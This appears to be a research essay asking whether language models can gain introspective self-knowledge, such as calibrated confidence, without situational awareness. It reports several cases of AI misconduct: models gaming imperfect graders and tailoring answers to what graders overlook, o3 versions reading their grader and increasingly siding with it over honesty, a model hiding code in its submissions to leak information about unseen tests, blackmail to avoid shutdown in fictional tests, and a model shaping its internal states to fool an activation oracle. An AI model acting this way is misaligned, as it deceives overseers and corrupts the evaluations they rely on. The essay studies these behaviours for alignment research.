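Nobody appears to have trained two models that differ only in whether they have read about AI and then compared both their introspection and their situational awareness. Two existing pairs come close. One consists of talkie, which was trained on old text, and a model of the same design trained with the same amount of computation on modern web pages. talkie-lm's *talkie 13b* offers both base models for download, so they would be easy to compare, but they differ in nearly everything they have read. Poor scanning also makes old text harder to learn from. In one of Levine and colleagues' tests, models trained on machine-transcribed pages learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on human-transcribed pages, or about 70% after some automatic cleaning. If talkie were worse calibrated than its twin, nobody could tell whether the cause was its ignorance of AI or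 transcription errors in its training data.

The models Tice and colleagues released are a much better match. But the filtered model kept basic knowledge of AI, and its post-training included more than two million ordinary assistant conversations, so it may be only slightly less aware of its situation than the unfiltered one. Comparing the two models before post-training would still be a useful start.

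In a proper test, researchers would go further and remove all the kinds of text in the first table, replacing them with other text of similar quality. They would train one model on this filtered data, a second on the unfiltered data, and a third on data that had lost an equal amount of text about something else, such as medicine. The third model would let them measure how much harm comes simply from having less varied data. All three would get the same post-training, with no examples about identity, and would learn from the same examples how to state their confidence.

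The tests of introspection would have to avoid words the filtered model didn't know. Researchers could ask the models how likely their answers are to be right, give them random preferences and ask how they weigh different factors, or check whether each model predicts its own answers better than the other models can. To test situational awareness, researchers would check whether the model could say what kind of thing it is and whether it behaved differently when its prompt contained signs of a test. They would also record how much it worked out about its situation during a long conversation.

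If the filtered model knew much less about its situation but introspected just as well, the two kinds of knowledge would be separable in training, at least for models of that size. If it introspected worse, it might have needed the situational facts, or it might have lost useful examples, such as assistants admitting that they don't know something. To find out which, the researchers could teach the filtered model the facts about AI without any examples of assistants expressing doubt. Only an improvement in its introspection would then suggest that the facts themselves had helped.

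Model size is a bigger obstacle than money. Each of Tice and colleagues' pretraining runs took about 20,000 hours of high-end chip time, which a well-funded research group could afford. But most of the evidence that models can report hidden preferences or injected thoughts comes from models with at least 14 billion parameters, so two 7-billion-parameter models might both fail at these tasks. Calibration would be a safer first test.

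Researchers may also be able to avoid training separate models. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that confines knowledge of a sensitive subject to modules inside the network, which developers can switch on or off. If one module held a model's knowledge of AI, researchers could test the same model with and without it. They would have to check that the rest of the network hadn't learned the same facts, which might be difficult for a subject that appears throughout the training data.

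### What a developer would give up

A model that didn't know what it was would be less truthful about itself. Almost everything it had read would be by humans about humans, so if a user asked whether it was a person, it might well say yes. Developers could train it to say that it doesn't know, but this would hint to the model that there was something to find out. They could also use an on-screen notice that the model never sees to tell users that they were talking to an AI. This would protect users but wouldn't stop the model from giving a false answer.

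Telling a model about itself is a promising way to improve its behaviour, and a developer would also lose that option. In *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), researchers at Anthropic trained models on generated documents about Claude's constitution, along with stories about AIs that behave well. They then put the models in fictional situations where they could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. The best mixture of documents and stories reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In separate runs, the benefits of the constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

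The documents taught these facts better than question-and-answer examples with the same content. The researchers think this is because a model learns what is true mainly from ordinary text in pretraining, and learns how to use that knowledge from conversations. Anthropic has described another method based on the same principle, in which a model first learns the contents of its developers' specification for it and is then trained to follow it.

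Filtering out text about AI has some benefit. Tice and colleagues tested their models before post-training by having them choose between a good and a bad action in thousands of invented situations. On questions drawn from articles about AI safety, the filtered model chose the bad action 31% of the time and the unfiltered one 45%. But a model trained on the unfiltered text plus many invented documents about AIs behaving well chose the bad action 9% of the time. Because these were two-way choices, we can't tell from them which model would be better at gaming a test. They do suggest that adding well-chosen text about AI improves behaviour more than filtering out text about AI.

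Some of this training does not depend on the model knowing what it is. Kutasov and colleagues also trained Claude Sonnet 4 on conversations in which a *user* faced an ethical dilemma and the model gave careful advice. Only 3 million tokens of this text reduced its misbehaviour in the fictional tests from 22% to about 1%. A model could learn to give good advice without knowing who built it, so a developer who wanted to keep it ignorant could still use much of this method. It is less certain that the advice would carry over to that model's own conduct, because Claude already had an idea of itself as an AI with principles.

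The AI's name also seems to matter, since Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the story was not called Claude. Kutasov and colleagues suggest that it then treated the situation as fiction and acted as AIs in stories usually do. A model trained on no text about AI would have no such stories to imitate, but its training data would still include many novels in which people blackmail each other.

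Models trained on documents about Claude gave different answers to "What does Claude think?" and "What do you think?", and the gap was still there in Claude Opus 4.5. They had learned what Claude believes without fully adopting those beliefs as their own. To close the gap, developers would have to strengthen the model's self-location, the part of situational awareness that a developer aiming for separation would most want to keep weak.

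## What the training objective would have to reward

A developer could remove every document about AI from the training data and still teach a model about its situation through reward. If a model scores better by taking its grader into account (the person or program that scores its answers), reinforcement learning will push it to do so. To produce introspective self-knowledge without situational awareness, an objective would have to meet two conditions:

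1. The reward depends on how accurately the model reports on itself.
2. Knowing about the trainer doesn't help the model earn the reward.

The second condition can be stated in terms of the value of information. Here, that value is how much the highest achievable average reward would rise if a model that knew only the question and its own state also knew everything about the grader. If the value is zero, the objective doesn't reward the model for learning about the grader. The model could still learn about the grader from text, so a developer would also need to filter the training data.

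### A reward for honest confidence

Developers usually train models to reason by giving a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lucky guess then earns as much as a well-founded answer, and admitting ignorance earns as little as a confident mistake. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had the model state its confidence as well, and used the reward

R = c − (q − c)².

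Here c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and q is the stated confidence, from 0 to 1. The model gains a point for being right and loses the squared gap between its confidence and the result. If it has a probability p of being right, its average reward is

p² − (q − p)².

The second term is zero only when q equals p, so the model does best by stating its true chance of being right. If that chance is 0.7, stating 0.7 earns an average reward of 0.49, while stating 1 earns 0.40. The first term grows with p, so the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

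A reward for calibration alone would lack this second property. A model could give a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence and lose nothing, whereas an honest answer with a 0.7 chance of being right would lose 0.21 on average. Adding a point for correctness doesn't solve the problem for every scoring rule. With a logarithmic penalty, an honest answer with an even chance of being right would earn 0.5 + ln 0.5, or about −0.19, which is worse than the zero for a deliberate error.

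This reward nearly meets both conditions. It is higher when the model's confidence is more accurate, and if the grader is always correct, a model can get the maximum without being aware that it is being trained.

Damani and colleagues tested it on the base version of Qwen2.5, with 7 billion parameters. The model trained on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset in which answering requires facts from two paragraphs. The researchers removed one of those paragraphs from a third of the examples and both from another third, so the model often lacked the evidence it needed. Calibration error in these results is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy, after grouping answers by confidence:

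| Measure | Before training | Reward for correctness only | Reward for correctness and confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on HotpotQA | 39.7% | 63.0% | 62.1% |
| Calibration error on HotpotQA | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| Accuracy on six other datasets | 53.3% | 53.9% | 56.2% |
| Calibration error on six other datasets | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.21 |

With training on mathematics instead, the new reward gave a calibration error of 0.10, compared with 0.26 for the ordinary reward, and almost the same accuracy. Changing the reward reduced calibration error much more than changing the instructions did. Asking the model trained with the ordinary reward to analyse its uncertainty before stating its confidence reduced its error on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the new reward had an error of 0.09 even without the analysis.

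An error of 0.21 on unfamiliar datasets is still large, and the model sometimes gave high confidence to several answers that couldn't all be right. The results also don't establish that its confidence was grounded in its inner state, since anyone reading a HotpotQA prompt can notice that a paragraph is missing. On mathematics, the researchers trained a separate network to judge written solutions. It scored 0.78 at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.67 for the confidence of the model trained with the new reward. The separate network started from the same base model, so it was not fully independent of the solver, but it had no access to the solver's activations.

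Geiping points out that most calibration training checks a model against correctness, which outsiders can observe, rather than against its internal state. Labels read from the live forward pass avoid this problem and would satisfy the first condition more directly.

### When the grader makes mistakes

The proof that honest confidence earns the highest reward assumes that the grader is always right. Even in this experiment, the HotpotQA grader may have made mistakes, because it required an exact match with the listed answer. It would have marked a correct answer of "USA" wrong if the listed answer was "United States". Strictly speaking, the training taught the model to estimate how likely its wording was to match the listed answer.

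An invented example shows what follows. Suppose a grader passes every right answer and also 20% of wrong ones. A model with a 0.7 chance of being right then has a chance of passing of

0.7 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.76,

and the best-paid confidence is 0.76, not 0.7:

| Stated confidence | Average reward from a perfect grader | Average reward from the lenient grader |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.450 | 0.510 |
| 0.70 | 0.490 | 0.574 |
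| 0.76 | 0.486 | 0.578 |
| 1.00 | 0.400 | 0.520 |

To maximize its reward, the model has to combine its own chance of being right with the grader's tendency to let mistakes through. If the grader accepts 20% of wrong answers, a model certain that its answer was wrong would do best to claim 20% confidence.

The model could do this without knowing that graders exist. If the error rate never changed, it could learn to convert its real confidence p into a stated confidence of 0.2 + 0.8p. Its reports would then be distorted out of habit, without any belief about its circumstances.

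Recognising the grader starts to increase a model's reward when graders differ. Suppose half the questions go to a strict grader that passes no wrong answers and half to a lax one that passes 40% of them. If a model can't distinguish the graders, its best strategy is to output 0.76 every time, for an average reward of 0.578. Distinguishing them lets it output 0.70 for the strict grader and 0.82 for the lax one, which raises the average to 0.581. The difference is tiny, so training might never teach the model to recognise its grader.

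Grading errors matter more when the model can choose what to answer. Suppose one answer has a 60% chance of being right, and the grader would pass it 5% of the time if it were wrong. Another has only a 50% chance of being right but sounds so authoritative that the grader would pass it 40% of the time if it were wrong. The first answer then has a 62% chance of passing, and the second has a 70% chance. If the model reports the confidence that maximizes its expected reward, that reward is 0.38 for the first answer and 0.49 for the second. A model that knew which mistakes its grader overlooked would choose the second answer, which is less likely to be right, and report 70% confidence in it instead of 50%.

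A developer who knows the error rate can correct for some of this. Since c is always 0 or 1, the reward simplifies to

R = 2qc − q².

The developer could correct for the lenient grader by setting c to −0.25 instead of 0 when it fails an answer. For the model with a 0.7 chance of being right, the average value of c would then be 0.76 − 0.24 × 0.25 = 0.7, and the model would again earn the most by reporting its honest confidence. But this works only if all wrong answers are equally likely to pass. If persuasive ones pass more often, the model can still gain by learning what persuades the grader.

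### Human approval and long tasks

Human graders overlook mistakes in less regular ways than a program does. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) argues that human feedback rewards a model for appearing harmless and ethical while it gets useful results. The paper adds that two kinds of self-related knowledge would help a model earn such rewards: knowing what it knows, so that it could give calibrated answers, and understanding which behaviour people want from machine learning systems. Human approval can therefore reward introspective self-knowledge and situational awareness together.

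A model can exploit its graders without understanding them. Ngo and colleagues describe a system that people trained to grab a ball with a claw. It learned to hold the claw between the ball and the camera, which looked like a successful grasp. It presumably had no concept of a camera or a person watching, and just repeated what earned approval. A model with situational awareness could exploit its graders selectively, when it expected nobody to notice.

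People are especially poor graders of self-reports, because they usually can't see the state that a report describes. They can judge only whether it sounds plausible. A rater who liked Gemini's six-step account of writing a poem would have been rewarding an imitation of human writers. How nearly a reward can meet the two conditions therefore depends on what there is to check the report against:

| Kind of report | What a developer can check it against | How a model could earn more without introspecting better |
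|---|---|---|
| Confidence in an answer | A list of right answers | Learning where the list or the matching is unreliable |
| Prediction of its own answer | The answer it gives when asked | Becoming more predictable |
| Weight of each consideration | Weights worked out from its choices | Making its choices fit a simple description |
| Full account of its reasoning | Usually someone's judgment of whether the account is plausible | Learning what the judge finds convincing |

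The shortcuts in the second and third rows spoil the measurement but don't require knowledge of the trainer. A model that answered "Togo" to everything would predict its own answers perfectly without any information about who was testing it. Understanding the judge is the main way to succeed only in the last row.

One way around this is to leave such reports out of training. Atkinson and colleagues' models learned to describe the weights behind their choices when training rewarded only the choices. Another way, which Geiping notes Perez and Long proposed in 2023, is to reward reports that developers can check and hope that the ability generalizes to reports they can't check. Damani and colleagues' results on other datasets show some generalization, but only from one kind of question to another, and reporting confidence on trivia is very different from giving a candid account of one's reasons.

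*Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* gives a general reason to expect trouble from imperfect graders. It trained models on four kinds of game, each with a loophole in its reward. One loophole concerned self-evaluation. The models often learned to exploit the loopholes, although nobody had told them to.

Knowledge of the grader is more useful on long tasks than on a trivia question, where a model has only one chance to score well. A model that writes software for several hours can look for the tests that will decide its score, find out which functions they call, and concentrate on those. The same grader then scores any report the model makes about its work, so "I'm 90% sure this works" can come to mean "I'm 90% sure the tests will pass."

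Some models already try to find out how they are being graded. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) reports that training versions of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, searched for or read the grader in up to a third of runs on some tests. It also cites an evaluation by METR, a research group that tests AI models, in which the later GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the tests it couldn't see.

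A developer who wanted to keep situational awareness low could reward self-reports only on short questions with definite answers. This would limit how much reward the model could gain by learning about its grader, but good calibration on short questions might not carry over to long tasks.

### Whether training makes models side with the grader

A model that has learned to please its grader is hard to distinguish from one that wants to do what its developers intend, because both behave the same way whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. Højmark and colleagues separated the two by changing what models believed about the grader. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and memos, which implied that the grader preferred one thing and the model's users or developers preferred the opposite. They fine-tuned a second copy on documents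 that reversed these preferences. Any difference between the two copies' behaviour showed whose preferences they followed.

For the main tests, the preferences concerned trivial matters of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. The researchers measured the gap between the copies as

logit R₁ − logit R₂, where logit R = ln(R / (1 − R)).

R₁ is how often the first copy used a style that the grader preferred, according to its documents, and R₂ is how often the second copy used the same style when the grader disliked it, according to its documents. A positive gap means that the model followed the grader's preference. The documents described what each party preferred but not how AI models responded, so the models had no example to imitate. As a check, the researchers trained three models to please the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership, respectively, and the method identified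 the right party each time.

They then tested versions of o3 from different points in a capabilities-focused reinforcement learning run with no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, later versions sided more with the grader. The gap changed comparatively little when the documents set users, leadership and a fictional EU law against each other, so the later versions hadn't simply become better at absorbing documents.

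Another test had more at stake. The model had promised a supervisor to be honest, and had to break the promise to complete its task:

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when the grader was said to reward task completion | Broke its promise when the grader was said to reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% |
| Later | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from about 0.7 to 4.2 on the log-odds scale. The later version was honest more often than the earlier one when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. A developer with a good grader would therefore have seen an improvement, but not the change in what the model was responding to.

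These results concern the part of situational awareness that is hardest to filter out. The documents gave every version of the model the same facts about the grader, but over the run the model became more likely to act on those facts as if they described its own grader. This is very close to self-location in Kokotajlo's sense, and to GamerFriend becoming chatty when told that its reward had changed. Even if a developer started with a model that made little use of such facts, ordinary capability training could teach it to use them.

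The study covers only coding tasks, and the documents about honesty seem to have made the models more honest in general, since both sets lowered the earlier version's rate of broken promises below its starting level. The effect may not occur in every training run. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), a course project, reports an attempt to reproduce it with Olmo 3 that found no such effect. Researchers can look into why, since Olmo's intermediate versions are public. The o3 run didn't reward introspection, so it can't show what a reward for calibrated confidence would do.

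Højmark and colleagues mention a finding by Anthropic that suggests how to test the second condition directly. Claude Fable 5 has an internal representation of its grader, and suppressing it during training lowered the model's reward, so the representation was helping the model earn reward. A developer could do the same to a model being trained for calibration. If suppressing all its representations of its grader left its reward unchanged, the objective would probably meet the condition. A fall in reward would be harder to interpret, because suppressing one representation can damage others.

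### Why variety may favour seeking reward

Developers usually want varied training because a model that practises on many kinds of task is more likely to handle new ones. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) sets out a mathematical framework for why traits spread during reinforcement learning. But it predicts that, with the same amount of computation, more varied training also favours strategies that work across many tasks, including seeking reward.

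To see why, suppose a model makes 10,000 attempts split evenly across ten tasks. It gets 1,000 attempts at each, which is enough to learn a good trick for every one. If it spreads the same 10,000 attempts over 1,000 tasks, it gets only ten at each. It then has very little practice with a trick that works on only one task, but it can still practice the strategy "work out what the grader wants and do that" on all 10,000 attempts, just as it could with ten tasks.

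A simple model of training makes this more exact. Let P be the probability that the model reasons about its reward on a given task, S its average reward when it does, and L its average reward when it relies on skills specific to the task. Its overall average is

P × S + (1 − P) × L.

Training raises P while S is greater than L. It also raises L as the model gets better at the task, so on a single task the specific skills may catch up before P has grown much. In simulations where reasoning about reward carried over between tasks and specific skills hardly did, reasoning about reward prevailed once there were enough tasks. The less often the model reasoned about reward at the start, the more tasks this took. These simulations assume that seeking reward has an advantage from the start and treat it as a single quantity, so they illustrate the argument but don't confirm it.

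A trait can also spread when the reward has nothing to do with it. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) borrows the Price equation from evolutionary biology, which in its simplest form is

change in the average of z = Cov(w, z) / (average of w).

Here z measures how strongly an action shows a trait, and w how much training multiplies that action's probability. In a small simulation, a trait that didn't affect the reward became more common if it tended to accompany good actions and less common if it tended to accompany bad ones. But if no action showed the trait, z was the same for every action, so its covariance with w was zero and the trait couldn't become more common.

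This gives data filtering another use. If a model never thinks about graders at the start of reinforcement learning, training has no such thoughts to strengthen. Filtering is unlikely to reduce their rate to zero, since a capable model might come up with the idea that something is scoring it. On the simple model above, a low starting rate would delay the change but not prevent it. Højmark and colleagues make the converse point that models with more situational awareness can discover reward-seeking sooner, even with the same amount of training.

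Training on varied tasks should favour both reward-seeking and consulting one's own confidence, because both strategies work on many tasks. A developer who narrowed the training to discourage reward-seeking might get a model that could tell how sure it was about trivia but not about anything else. Existing evidence suggests that one kind of self-knowledge often fails to transfer to others.

Varying the questions but scoring every answer the same way might keep reward-seeking low, though nobody appears to have tested this. A model could practise on chemistry, history and arithmetic, with the same scoring formula and carefully checked answers throughout. It would still have to work out what it knew for each question, while having little to learn about the grading.

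Training on more varied tasks also may not remove reward-seeking that has already developed. New tasks normally expose a model that has learned the wrong lesson, because that lesson produces wrong answers on some of them. But a model that correctly anticipates what its graders want also scores well on the new tasks, as Højmark and colleagues point out, so training doesn't penalise its reward-seeking.

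### Keeping the knowledge outside the model

Developers could also build something else to report on the model, rather than train it to report on itself. An activation oracle is a second network that takes a model's activations as input and answers questions about them in words. An introspection adapter is a small set of weights that researchers add to a model to make it describe behaviour it learned in training. In both cases, the original model doesn't need a reward for self-reports, so it has no grader of self-reports to learn about.

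Damani and colleagues measured how well simpler outside components can judge a model's answers. One was the separate network that read the question and the written solution. Another was a linear probe on the activations in the model's final layer. They applied both to the model trained only for correctness, and compared the results with the stated confidence of the model trained with the new reward:

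| Source of the confidence | Telling right from wrong on HotpotQA | Calibration error on HotpotQA | Telling right from wrong on other datasets | Calibration error on other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself, after training for confidence | 0.69 | 0.03 | 0.68 | 0.21 |
| Separate network | 0.66 | 0.07 | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| Linear probe | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.53 | 0.38 |

The separate network did almost as well as the model on familiar questions but fell further behind on unfamiliar ones. The probe was barely better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones, although its average confidence on HotpotQA was reasonable. Damani and colleagues suggest that a single model may do better because it can use the same internal representations to solve a problem and to judge the solution. An activation oracle is much more powerful than a linear probe and might recover more, so these figures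 are a low standard for it.

Whether the result is still self-knowledge depends on what counts as part of the model. Geiping observes that an external decoder's output isn't accessible to the model it reads. An oracle may correctly report that a model is unsure about the Danube without the model having that information, in which case the model couldn't use it to check its work or pass the question to someone else. The developer could put the report in the model's prompt, but the model would then learn of its uncertainty from outside, like Song and colleagues' sleeper, who learns of a fever by being shown a thermometer.

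An adapter is a harder case because the words come from the altered model itself. Geiping counts its reports as only partly the model's own, and classes them as reports on outward behaviour learned from stored examples, not on a present internal state. With the adapter switched off, the model would have the same habits but could not describe them. If we say that the model and adapter together have self-knowledge that the model alone lacks, then the situational awareness that matters is also that of the two together, and an adapter that had learned from descriptions of trained habits might well introduce the idea of training.

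The line between a model's self-knowledge and an external tool for reading the model was already blurred in early work on calibration. Kadavath and colleagues added a small extra output to a model to estimate what it knows, and Geiping lists their study among those that build external decoders. It seems reasonable to count such an output as self-knowledge if the model can use it when deciding what to say or do, and as an external tool otherwise.

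This distinction may not matter much for oversight. A user who wants to know whether to trust an answer can read a confidence score from an instrument as easily as from the model. The instrument can also contain any amount of knowledge about neural networks and deception tests, since it takes no actions and the model never sees what it contains. Its training still has to meet the first condition, because an instrument trained on explanations that researchers merely found convincing would learn to produce convincing explanations, whether or not they were accurate.

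A developer would also have to keep the instrument's readings out of the model's reward. Suppose an oracle estimated a model's confidence in its answer from its internal states, and the developer lowered the reward whenever the model stated more confidence than the oracle estimated. The oracle would then be another grader that makes mistakes, and the model could get more reward by learning to have internal states that the oracle misreads.
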